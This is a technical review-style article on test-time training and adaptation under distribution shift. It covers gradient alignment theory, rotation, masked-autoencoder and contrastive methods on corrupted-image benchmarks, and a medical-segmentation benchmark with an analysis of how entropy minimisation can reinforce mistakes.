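# Test-time training under distribution shift: when adaptation tuned to one family of tasks fails on another

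## What test-time training is and what can shift

Test-time training (TTT) is a machine learning method in which a trained model updates some of its weights before it answers, using data derived from the input or from the small task to which the input belongs. Ordinarily, engineers freeze a model's weights after training and use the same weights for every input. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed TTT for image recognition as a remedy for distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use.

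Test-time training is meant to help models handle unfamiliar data, but people have to decide what the model trains on at test time, how large the updates are and which weights can change. They make these decisions while looking at a particular family of tasks, so the method is fitted to that family and may help less, or do harm, on another.

### The update

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient. Take a model with one weight w that predicts w·x, and let the loss be half the squared error. If w = 3, x = 1 and the correct output is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 1. A step of size 0.1 moves w to 2.9,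 and the loss falls to 0.405. Training repeats this step over many examples.

At test time the correct output is the very thing nobody knows, so the loss one cares about is out of reach. TTT puts an auxiliary loss in its place, one that the model can compute without a label, for instance by hiding part of an image and measuring how well the model fills the gap. The update is then

θ_x = θ_0 − η∇L_aux(x; θ_0)

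Here θ_0 denotes the base model's weights before any test-time update, x is the test input, and L_aux is the auxiliary loss. The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient of L_aux with respect to the weights, taken at θ_0, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The updated weights, θ_x, depend on x, and the model uses them to answer x. Many methods take several steps, each starting where the last one ended. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) writes the update this way for language models and trains on reasoning trajectories for the question at hand.

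Why should lowering one loss lower another? For a small step, a first-order approximation gives

L_main(θ_x) ≈ L_main(θ_0) − η⟨∇L_main, ∇L_aux⟩

where L_main is the loss one cares about and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case the step helps. If the inner product is negative, the same step makes the answer worse. Sun and colleagues turned the favourable case into a theorem for losses that are convex and smooth with bounded gradients: whenever the inner product exceeds a fixed positive margin, one step with a suitably small learning rate lowers the main loss. Deep networks are not convex, so the theorem is a guide to them and no guarantee. Nor can anyone check its condition on a live input, since the gradient of the main loss requires the missing label.

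The idea is older than deep learning. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, trace it to Vladimir Vapnik's advice against solving a more general problem than the one at hand, and to transductive learning, which uses the test data during training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) points to locally weighted regression in the 1970s and local learning in the 1990s, which fit a model to the training examples nearest to a test point before predicting.

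### Which weights move, and how long the change lasts

An update may change every weight or only a few. Because large language models have so many weights, practitioners often use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the base model exactly. However, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* that low-rank updates confine adaptation to a space fixed in advance. Updating all the weights can correct a wider range of errors, but a misleading auxiliary loss can then damage more of the model.

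The cautious schedule resets the model after every input. It answers x with θ_x, discards θ_x, and starts the next input from θ_0. A bad update therefore affects only the input that caused it, and the order of the inputs doesn't matter. However, each update can use only one input.

Carrying updates forward means replacing θ_0 in the formula with the weights from the previous input, so the model gradually learns what the inputs in the stream have in common. For this version, Sun and colleagues assume that the inputs come from the same shift or from one that changes smoothly. If they don't, the model starts each new input with weights adapted to something else. Errors can also compound, particularly when a method trains on the model's own guesses, and over a long stream the model may lose abilities it had at the start.

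A batch schedule computes one update from several inputs by averaging their auxiliary gradients. The average is less noisy than a single gradient if the inputs have shifted in similar ways, but in a batch of half foggy and half overexposed photographs, the two groups' gradients push the weights in different directions. Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, also include methods that pass over an entire unlabelled test set several times before giving any answer.

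Niu and colleagues point out that these schedules mix two separate choices: how much data goes into one update, and how long the update persists. A method can update on a batch and then reset, or update on single inputs and never reset. The distinction matters when reading results because a model that has kept its updates across 10,000 unlabelled images has learned from far more of the new distribution than a model that resets, even if the papers report both under the same name.

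### Neighbouring methods

Ordinary fine-tuning also takes gradient steps from already trained weights, but it normally happens once, before deployment, and produces one set of weights for every later input. Liang and colleagues add that it needs some labelled data from the new domain, which the basic form of TTT does not. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, note that "fine-tuning" can mean updating all weights, freezing some layers, or training an adapter. TTT differs in when the update happens and which inputs it serves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) places TTT between inference with frozen weights and offline training, and describes its updates as persistent, like those of training. They persist only under schedules that do not reset the weights.

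In-context learning changes no weights. A user puts a few solved examples into the prompt, and the model infers the task from them. The same examples can also serve as adaptation data, the examples on which the test-time update runs. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) studies the two methods together. *Sensi* (2026) notes that longer reasoning through chain-of-thought prompting uses more computation on an answer but leaves the parameters frozen.

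Domain adaptation is the closest to TTT in purpose. Its methods train a model for one target distribution, using labelled data from the old distribution and usually unlabelled data from the new one. The developer must therefore know the target and have a sample of it before deployment. TTT does not require this because it uses the test input as the sample.

TTT is a form of test-time adaptation, a wider class that also includes methods that adjust only a prompt, or only the running averages that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. Niu and colleagues reserve the name test-time training for methods that prepare an auxiliary objective during the original training, but *Learning to Discover at Test Time* applies it to any training that sets up a possibly different learning problem for each test instance. The broader usage is more convenient for language models, since people often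 adapt a model that somebody else trained without adaptation in mind.

### What can shift

A distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and their correct labels y factors in two ways, as p(x)p(y|x) and as p(y)p(x|y), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Shift Happens* (2021) adopts the categories from *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which are covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift and all other shifts.

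In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a program that learned to read road signs from summer photographs may have to read them in snow, which changes how a stop sign looks but not its label. Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, changes how often each label occurs, p(y), while the inputs within each label look the same as before. For example, a program that classifies patients by their symptoms might be built on a full year of records and used in January, when influenza is more common but an individual case looks the same as it did in June. If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' theorem can correct the program's predictions without any training. If influenza made up 10 per cent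 of the records and now makes up 30 per cent of cases, reweighting by the new frequencies raises a predicted 40 per cent chance of influenza to 72 per cent.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in a lender's loan policy. An application with the same income and debts used to come from a good borrower and now comes from a bad one. *Shift Happens* calls concept shift hard to adapt to in general, because the relation has changed in an unknown way, and Afdideh and colleagues note that correcting it typically requires labelled data. Different kinds of shift often occur together in practice, as Niu and colleagues stress for covariate and label shift.

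The task itself can also shift. In this setting, each test item is a small task with its own rule, and tasks are drawn from a distribution over rules. For example, a spreadsheet assistant might complete a column from three filled cells. Its makers tuned it on columns where the rule rearranges text, such as turning "Ada Lovelace" into "Lovelace, A.", but a user opens a sheet where the rule converts miles to kilometres. This is a shift because the new kind of rule is outside the task distribution used for tuning. A new rule alone would not be a shift, since rules already varied from column to column during tuning.

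The miles column differs from snow on a road sign in what adaptation has to accomplish. With the sign, the base model already has the right rule, but snow disturbs the input. An update succeeds if it returns the internal signals to where that rule works. The cells in the miles column are perfectly legible, but even flawlessly applying the old kind of rule gives the wrong answer for every one.

In its basic form, the update computes θ_x from only θ_0, η and x. If two worlds have identical inputs but opposite labels, the auxiliary losses are the same in both, and so are the gradients, the adapted weights and the answers. Any accuracy the update gains in one world is therefore lost in the other. A label-free update can help with a changed rule only where the change is also detectable in the inputs. To follow a new rule, the model needs adaptation data that contain evidence of it, such as the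 three filled cells. Even then, many rules usually fit a handful of examples, and which one a few gradient steps will reach depends on the starting weights.

### Where tuning to a task family enters

The base model's training corpus determines what θ_0 can represent and therefore what adaptation can reach in a few steps. Breadth matters as well as size, since a billion more photographs of summer roads would add little about snow. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* distinguishes two reasons why a fixed model falls short. It may lack the capacity to be good at every possible input at once, or it may have had too little relevant data, and as models grow the second is often the limiting factor. A broader corpus can also turn an out-of-distribution test into an in-distribution one, so a better score after a change of base model does not necessarily mean that the adaptation itself can handle larger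 shifts.

The recipe for making adaptation data also carries assumptions. Masking part of a photograph assumes that the visible part constrains the hidden part. Mirroring a puzzle to get more examples assumes that the mirrored puzzle obeys the same rule, which is false if the rule is "move everything to the left". Such assumptions are easy to miss because they hold throughout the family of tasks the recipe was designed for.

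Test-time training also depends on its adaptation settings, which include the learning rate, the number of steps and the choice of layers. For a small linear model, Sun and colleagues derive the learning rate that would bring the main loss to zero in one step. That rate depends on the unknown label, so it can't be computed from the test input alone. In all their experiments, they used 0.001, the learning rate from the last epoch of training. *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, which trains a language model on one hard problem at a time, reports that its learning rate, batch size and LoRA rank stayed fixed after the project's first iterations. Both approaches reuse values that worked in one setting, and a step size that suits that setting may be too small or far too large in another.

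The last entry is a meta-learned starting point. Meta-learning trains a model across many tasks so that a few update steps work well on a new one. In the notation above, with τ for a task and P for the distribution from which the training tasks come, it looks for the θ_0 that minimises

the average over τ drawn from P of L_main(τ; θ_0 − η∇L_aux(τ; θ_0))

An inner optimisation step adapts the model to a task, and an outer search adjusts the starting weights so that the inner step works well. The best-known version is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Liang and colleagues describe as learning an initialisation suited to fast learning from few samples and few steps. Of the four entry points, this one ties the method to a task family most explicitly, because the objective includes the task distribution P. The objective does not reward starting weights for adapting well to tasks that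 have zero probability under P.

### Measuring transfer

Whether adaptation survives a change of distribution is a question about a difference. Call the new distribution Q. Transfer is the adapted model's gain over the same unadapted model on Q:

transfer on Q = accuracy on Q after the update − accuracy on Q before it

A positive value means that adaptation still helps, and a negative value means that the user would have done better to leave the model alone. Raw accuracy does not distinguish these cases, because it also depends on the difficulty of the data and the quality of the base model. For example, a strong model might score 80 per cent on new tasks without adaptation and 77 per cent with it, while a weak model improves from 20 to 30 per cent. The strong model would still have the higher accuracy, even though adaptation hurt it and helped the weak one.

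In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, the adapted model's accuracy fell on a new test set, but its gain over the same model held fixed rose. The new set was built to match an older one as closely as possible. The adapted model made errors on 15.9 per cent of the new images, about twice its rate on the old set, so by that measure the method failed to carry over. The fixed model made errors on 16.7 per cent, so adaptation gained 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 on the old set. Part of the difference arises because a model with more errors has more to correct. As a share of the fixed model's errors, the gain still roughly doubled, from 2.5 to 4.8 per cent.

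The definition's baseline, "the same unadapted model", affects how much improvement is attributed to test-time training. A plain network trained without the auxiliary task erred on 17.4 per cent of the new images. The method appears to gain 1.5 points over that network, but 0.7 of them come from adding the auxiliary task to training and would be there with no test-time update. In tasks that come with solved examples, the unadapted model should have those examples in its prompt. Otherwise, the weight update gets credit for information that the baseline never received.

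Even a careful comparison of a model before and after adaptation can mislead if the model was meta-learned. Meta-learning optimizes the weights only for performance after the inner step, so the model may perform poorly before it. Adaptation can then produce a large gain without making the model any better than an ordinary one. A fair test needs a second baseline, a model of the same size that was trained on the same corpus in the usual way and never adapts.

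## Corrupted photographs: adapting by predicting rotation

Sun and colleagues built test-time training around a task that needs no human labels. A program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and a network predicts the angle. Because the program chose the angle, it can check the prediction for any photograph, including one that arrives after deployment. To predict well, the network has to learn features such as where the sky usually is and how a dog stands, and the hope is that the same features help it recognise the object.

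### One encoder, two heads

The network is shaped like a Y. Its lower layers, the shared encoder, turn an image into features, which feed two branches. The main head classifies the object, and the auxiliary head predicts the angle by which the image was rotated. In joint training, Sun and colleagues add the two losses and update the encoder and both heads on the same labelled photographs.

At test time, the program makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the test image, rotates them, and takes a gradient step on the rotation loss. It does this ten times with fresh copies, updating the encoder but not the main head. The main head then classifies the object using the updated encoder's features, and the program restores the old weights before the next image. In the online version, the program takes one step per image and keeps the updated weights.

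Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal signals by averages over a batch. When a network adapts to a single image, the batch contains only near-copies of that image, which give poor averages. Sun and colleagues therefore switched to group normalisation, which doesn't depend on the batch. Adapting also slows answering by a factor of twice the batch size times the number of steps, so ten steps on batches of 32 would make it 640 times slower.

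### Fifteen kinds of damage

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made a damaged version of the test images, CIFAR-10-C, with 15 types of corruption (kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital artefact) at five levels of severity. Under the benchmark's rules, a model trains only on the clean photographs. These are the error rates at the highest severity, with the averages computed from the 15 individual results:

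| Error (%) | Plain network | Joint training, no update | TTT, reset each time | TTT, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 50.5 | 49.4 | 45.6 | 25.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.7 | 48.5 | 46.1 | 34.4 |
| Fog | 28.1 | 27.5 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Brightness | 13.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 11.2 |
| Pixelation | 55.8 | 51.6 | 47.2 | 18.1 |
| Average of all 15 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 20.4 |

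When the model was reset after each image, the update beat joint training on all 15 corruptions, by an average of 2.3 points. The online version gained 12.9 points. It learned from far more images, and it also benefited from streams that each contained a single corruption in shuffled order. Sun and colleagues found that online adaptation still helped when noise grew slowly from the mildest level to the worst, but they did not test abrupt changes of corruption, such as from fog to pixelation. At the mildest severity there was little left to gain, and on defocus blur at that level the online version had a slightly higher error rate than the fixed model, 8.5 per cent against 8.2.

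The online version beat a domain adaptation method on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although that method could train on the entire unlabelled test set in advance. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that domain adaptation has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while the online model can forget the clean ones, which helps for as long as the corruption lasts.

On ImageNet-C, which applies the same corruptions to larger photographs from 1,000 classes, the results varied much more from one corruption to another. Under Gaussian noise, the network reached 2.1 per cent accuracy with joint training alone, 3.1 per cent with single-image updates and 26.3 per cent with online updates. Under glass blur, accuracy stayed between 6.6 and 6.8 per cent whatever the method.

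Gains also varied with the object. Sun and colleagues took video frames from seven of the CIFAR-10 classes, shrank them, and gave them to the CIFAR-10 network. Compared with joint training, single-image updates raised accuracy from 66.7 to 77.8 per cent on ships and from 15.5 to 21.6 per cent on dogs, but left it at 70.2 per cent on airplanes. Many airplane frames had black bars on two sides, which give away the rotation, and an airplane alone in the sky often has no obvious right way up. Predicting the rotation was therefore too easy in some frames and nearly impossible in others. This can't be the whole explanation, because cars also gained nothing, and a car has an obvious right way up.

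### When a step on one loss lowers the other

Sun and colleagues' theorem on aligned gradients assumes that the main loss is differentiable, convex and β-smooth in the weights, and that neither gradient is ever longer than G. Convex means that the loss surface never curves downwards, and β-smooth means that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd. If the inner product of the two gradients exceeds a positive margin ε, a step size of η = ε/(βG²) guarantees that the main loss falls.

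The proof starts from the inequality

L_main(θ_x) ≤ L_main(θ_0) − η⟨∇L_main, ∇L_aux⟩ + (η²β/2)‖∇L_aux‖²

The second term on the right is the gain from alignment. The third is the most that curvature can reduce that gain, and since it grows with the square of η, it matters less for small steps. At the theorem's step size, the gain is more than ε²/(βG²), and curvature reduces it by at most ε²/(2βG²). The inequality needs only smoothness, so convexity matters less here than the theorem's wording suggests. For a deep network, the bigger problems are that β may be very large and that the gradients change over the ten steps.

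Suppose a model has two weights, the main gradient is (1, 0), the auxiliary gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the step size is 0.1. The inner product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the main loss falls by about 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Curvature can offset at most 0.005 of this fall if β is 1, but up to 0.1 if β is 20, in which case the main loss could rise.

Suppose a new shift changes the main gradient to (−1, 0) and leaves the auxiliary gradient unchanged. The program takes the same step, and the main loss rises by about 0.06. The auxiliary loss falls as much as before, so someone watching it would think adaptation was going well.

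Sun and colleagues used the labels to check afterwards whether the gradients were aligned. Across all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the average inner product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from single-image updates and 0.89 with the improvement from online updates. This strongly supports the idea that alignment matters in deep networks too. Some of the correlation may come from severity alone, since a badly corrupted set can produce both larger gradients and more errors to correct. The averages also don't show which individual images the update helped.

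### Preparing the model for the update

In a small linear version of the network, the gradients align if the two heads err in the same direction and their weights point in broadly the same direction. Training sets those weights, so alignment depends partly on decisions developers make before the test image arrives.

Evidence for this comes from medical imaging. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel, 2022) studies accelerated MRI, in which a scanner records only some of the usual measurements and a network reconstructs the full image. This is a form of compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. The auxiliary loss measures the difference between the real measurements and those the reconstructed image would have produced in the scanner.

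They scored reconstructions by structural similarity, where 1 means identical to the reference image. On brain scans, a standard network trained on knees scored 0.852 and one trained on brains scored 0.919. When they included the auxiliary loss in training and updated the network on each scan, the knee-trained network reached 0.9225 and the brain-trained one 0.9234. Across four shifts and two network designs, the method closed 87 to 99 per cent of the gap between training on the wrong kind of data and the right kind.

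Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues then applied the test-time update to networks trained without the auxiliary loss. They report minimal improvement for the shift from knees to brains and none for the shift to another institution's scans, but their scores look worse than that. The update lowered quality in six of the eight combinations of network and shift, including a fall from 0.683 to 0.613 for the standard network on the other institution's scans. They also tried a Y-shaped network with denoising as its auxiliary task, which is closer to the rotation method. Although its training included denoising, this did not make the model more robust.

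MRI reconstruction is unusually well suited to test-time training because the measurements constrain the image that the network has to produce. A photograph of a ship includes no comparable measurement of the label "ship". Zalbagi Darestani and colleagues make this point and add that different shifts may require different auxiliary losses.

Joint training does not reliably prepare an image classifier for test-time updates either. In *MT3*, Bartler, Bühler and colleagues (2021) replaced rotation with a task in which the network sees two altered versions of an image and predicts its own internal representation of one from the other. Joint training with this task gave 74.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The test-time update then lowered accuracy to 73.5 per cent, and ten steps lowered it more than one did.

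To fix this, Bartler and colleagues meta-learned the starting weights, using one step on the auxiliary loss as the inner step. They made the training tasks differ by applying the same random blur, noise or brightness change to every image in a batch. Adaptation raised the resulting model's accuracy from 71.4 to 75.6 per cent. The jointly trained network that never adapts is a fairer baseline for a meta-learned model, and the gain over it was 1.6 points, or 0.9 on the 100-class version of the benchmark. Bartler and colleagues also warn that their artificial noise and brightness changes overlap with two of the test corruptions, although both models in this comparison were trained with those changes.

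### How a helpful update goes too far

In *TTT++* (2021), Liu, Kothari and colleagues studied large shifts. They built a two-dimensional problem from two interlocking crescents of points. The main task is to say which crescent a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to say which side of a dividing line it is on. The two answers usually agree, and a small network learned both tasks with over 99 per cent accuracy. They then shifted and rotated all the points, in 150 different set-ups.

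Under mild shifts, ordinary test-time training worked well. As the shifts grew, it lost its effect, and in some cases it moved the boundary between the crescents further from its correct position. A large shift sends the points to a region of feature space that neither head was trained on. The auxiliary loss pulls them towards places where the auxiliary head gives the right answers, but there are many such places, and the main head is wrong in some of them. The gradient theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one step and the failure can develop over many.

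Liu and colleagues also calculated how accurate the main head would be if the encoder overfitted so completely that its features retained nothing about the main task beyond the auxiliary label. With the feature distributions aligned, accuracy is then

the sum over auxiliary labels s of P(s) × the sum over main labels m of P(m|s)²

For two classes and an auxiliary label that agrees with the right answer 90 per cent of the time, this formula gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent. With 70 per cent agreement it gives 58 per cent, which is close to chance. Rotation does worst by this formula because the program picks the angle at random, so the angle carries no information about the object. A ten-class model whose features had kept only the angle would be right 10 per cent of the time. A few small steps don't take a network that far, but the formula is a reason to worry about long adaptation with a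 loosely related task.

Their solution was to record the mean and covariance of the training features before deployment and store them with the model. At test time, they added a penalty for features whose mean and covariance drifted from the stored values. They also replaced rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. In one of the large-shift crescent problems, the full method, TTT++, raised accuracy from 50 to 93 per cent.

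Liu and colleagues adapted on batches of 256 images, so their results aren't comparable with results from single-image updates. On CIFAR-10-C, their unadapted model misclassified 29.1 per cent of images. Rotation-based training lowered the error rate to 14.3 per cent, and TTT++ lowered it to 9.8. The feature penalty alone lowered it to 11.9.

On CIFAR-10.1, the closely matched new test set of ordinary photographs on which Sun and colleagues had found a small gain, the feature penalty alone gained nothing, leaving errors at 12.1 per cent. Two widely used adaptation methods, which had roughly halved the errors on corrupted images, made the model worse. Recomputing the batch normalisation averages raised errors to 14.1 per cent, and TENT, which also pushes the model towards confident predictions, raised them to 13.4 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that all the images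 have shifted in a similar way. That assumption holds when a program adds the same noise to every image, but not when photographs differ from the old ones in many small ways. Methods with a separate auxiliary task did better, with errors of 11.0 per cent for rotation and 9.5 per cent for TTT++.

The penalty assumes that the training features are the right target. If a camera in a harbour mostly sends images of ships, their average features should differ from those of a balanced training set, and pulling them back towards the training mean could do harm. The theory behind TTT++ assumes there is no such label shift.

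### Filling in missing patches

Another way to reduce the risk is to use a puzzle that suits more kinds of image. Predicting rotation can be too easy for a landscape, where the horizon shows which way is up, and too hard for a lizard photographed from above. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, instead hide three quarters of an image's patches and train the network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Reconstruction suits more images because almost all natural images have hidden parts that resemble the visible ones.

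They start from an encoder that already learned to fill in missing patches on ImageNet, and freeze it while they train a new main head to recognise objects from its features. The usual alternative, fine-tuning the encoder for recognition, gives a slightly better model without test-time training but works badly with it. The encoder first specialises in recognition, and the test-time update then pulls it back towards reconstruction and destroys features that the main head needs. For each test image, the program takes 20 training steps on the reconstruction loss, classifies the image, and resets the weights.

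On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, these updates raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 32.1 to 43.3 per cent. The fine-tuned model that never adapts averaged 34.4, so the gain over this better baseline was about 9 points instead of 11. Single-image rotation training, which used a different network, had raised average accuracy from 14.4 to 16.4 per cent. Under glass blur, where rotation had no effect, masking doubled accuracy from 18.4 to 36.9 per cent. Accuracy on images with very low contrast rose much less, from 6.4 to 9.8 per cent.

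Both networks learned from the ImageNet training set, so more training data doesn't explain the difference. But the masking network is much larger and has a different architecture, so the auxiliary task can't be credited with the whole difference. More direct evidence that the task matters comes from classes that look much the same at any angle. Gandelsman and colleagues found that rotation-based updates reduced the number of correct answers on these classes, while masking still increased it.

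They chose not to train on images with randomly altered brightness, contrast or colour, although this would have improved their scores, because many of these alterations resemble the test corruptions. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered a great deal. With AdamW, which was used in the original training, accuracy fell after too many steps, and there is no obvious way to tell from a single unlabelled image when to stop. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, accuracy kept improving throughout, so the choice of stopping point mattered less.

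### Two encoders in place of one

In *CTA*, Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) proposed Cross-Task Alignment, which trains two separate encoders instead of a shared one. The first learns to recognise objects from labels, and the second learns by the same contrastive task that Liu and colleagues used. The first encoder then stays fixed while the second learns to produce matching features for the same images, so that the classifier trained on the first can work with the second. At test time, the program discards the first encoder and updates the second on the contrastive loss.

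Barbeau and colleagues checked whether this prevents the drift that Liu and colleagues described. In a Y-shaped network with the same two tasks, 20 rounds of adaptation moved the features further from those the classifier was trained on, increasing the distance from 83.0 to 107.5. With the new method, the distance shrank slightly, from 192.1 to 190.4. They measured the two distances at different points in the networks, so only the directions of change are comparable.

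Accuracy at the highest severity, with updates on batches of 128 images, was as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary network | Aligned encoder, no update | Aligned encoder, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 66.0 | 71.7 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100-C (100 classes) | 42.9 | 46.7 | 64.0 |
| TinyImageNet-C (200 classes) | 25.5 | 24.7 | 41.8 |

The test-time update accounts for 16 to 17 points on each benchmark, and the rest of the change comes from training. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 82.9, 60.7 and 37.5 per cent. On the two benchmarks with more classes, however, earlier methods did better on some corruptions, including impulse noise. The ranking also depends on the set-up. TTT++ scored 81.5 per cent on CIFAR-10-C in this comparison, but Liu and colleagues had reported 90.2.

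The ordinary network in the first column had 50 layers and was pretrained on ImageNet. It classified 95.8 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, nearly five points more than the 26-layer network that Sun and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 alone. On the corrupted images, the larger network averaged 66.0 per cent and the smaller one 65.4. The training recipes differ in other ways too, but the extra layers and the million or so additional photographs added almost no resistance to the corruptions. ImageNet adds many kinds of object, but few of its pictures look like the damaged ones in the test.

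All three benchmarks use the same 15 synthetic corruptions. Barbeau and colleagues did not test their method on naturally shifted photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.1, where other methods that did well on the corruptions had either failed to improve the model or made it worse.

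## Medical scans: choosing adaptation settings without labels

Medical scans vary between hospitals because of differences in scanners, tissue stains and patients. Like the photographs in CIFAR-10.1, they differ from the training data in many small ways at once. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*, compared twenty test-time adaptation methods on seven such shifts. In 34 of the 140 combinations of method and shift, the adapted model scored lower than the unadapted model.

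### Seven kinds of scan

The task was segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue, and so produces a mask over the image. The main score, Dice, measures how well this mask overlaps with an expert's:

Dice = 2 × shared pixels / (pixels in the model's mask + pixels in the expert's mask)

If the model marks 80 pixels, the expert marks 100 and 72 are in both sets, Dice is (2 × 72)/(80 + 100) = 0.8. A second score, HD95, measures how far apart the two outlines are after discarding the largest 5 per cent of distances, so lower is better.

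For each kind of scan, Yu and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on one collection and tested it on another. The brain tumour model, for example, learned from 1,350 cases in a large international collection and then received 60 from sub-Saharan Africa. The chest X-ray model went from Shenzhen to an American county. All the methods started from the same trained network, and none could use the original training data. These are the Dice scores, with the three tumour regions averaged for MRI:

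| Task | Test images | Unadapted, original collection | Unadapted, new collection | TENT | Best method | Methods below unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour, MRI | 60 | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 2 |
| Liver, CT | 20 | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Thyroid nodule, ultrasound | 637 | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.555 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Back of the eye, photograph | 290 | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.932 | 4 |
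| Lungs, X-ray | 138 | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.933 | 0.966 | 2 |
| Skin lesion, photograph | 200 | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.926 | 11 |
| Gland tissue, microscope | 2,208 | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.871 | 14 |

The four families of methods change the image before the model receives it, align the model's internal features, train on the model's own predictions, or add prior knowledge such as the usual shape of an organ. SFDA-FSM, which gives the new images the visual style of the old ones, had the highest Dice score on five of the seven tasks. Only SFDA-FSM, AIF-SFDA and ProSFDA improved on the unadapted model on all seven.

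Methods that did well on several kinds of scan could still do poorly on another. SmaRT, which several members of the same team had developed for brain MRI, came second on CT, ultrasound, X-rays and skin lesions, but last of twenty methods on gland tissue. UDA-MIMA, designed for MRI and CT, raised the Dice score by 0.15 on ultrasound but lowered it by 0.06 on skin lesions.

In Yu and colleagues' results, 31 of the 34 drops in score occurred on the four tasks they class as mild shifts, although they warn that several methods get much worse under large shifts. One likely reason is that a model that still performs nearly as well as it did on its original data has little to gain from adaptation and much to lose. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) reports the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C, where TENT helped most on severe corruptions and did slight harm on a few mild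 ones. But this doesn't explain the X-ray results, where the model had also lost little performance and only two methods made it worse. Yu and colleagues point to differences in staining and scanning for gland tissue, and to hair, glare and small, faint lesions for skin.

The benchmark has only one pair of collections for each kind of scan, so a bad result on gland tissue may be specific to those two collections. Two different methods also have the same ultrasound Dice score and standard deviation to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

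### How TENT can sharpen a mistake

TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, uses entropy as its auxiliary loss. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If a model gives a pixel a probability p of being tumour, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If a model assigns probability p to one of two classes, the entropy of its prediction is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Confident predictions tend to be right more often than less confident ones, so TENT trains the model to be more confident.

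For each batch of test data, it recomputes the averages in the model's normalisation layers, makes predictions and averages their entropy. It then takes a gradient step that changes only the scale and shift parameters in those layers, and carries the new values over to the next batch.

For one pixel, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the model's raw score for "tumour". The gradient of the entropy with respect to z is −z·p(1 − p), so the step moves z further from zero without changing its sign. For p = 0.6, z is about 0.41, and a step of size 1 raises z to 0.50 and p to 0.62. This improves the prediction if the pixel is tumour, but makes the model more confident in a mistake if it is healthy. In terms of Sun and colleagues' theorem, the entropy gradient for an isolated pixel aligns with the main gradient only if the prediction is already right.

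TENT can still correct mistakes because all the pixels share the same weights. If the model labels most pixels in a similar-looking group correctly, making those predictions more confident can also correct the rest, but if most of the labels are wrong, the correct ones can become wrong too.

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) observed both outcomes in a simpler task, classifying patches of breast tissue as normal or tumour. They trained a network on patches from one hospital and adapted it to patches from others. About half the patches were normal at each hospital shown in the paper. At one of them, the unadapted network classified 62.8 per cent of patches as normal, and entropy minimisation reduced this to 52.4 per cent. At another, entropy minimisation raised the share from 85 to 100 per cent, so the network no longer detected any tumours.

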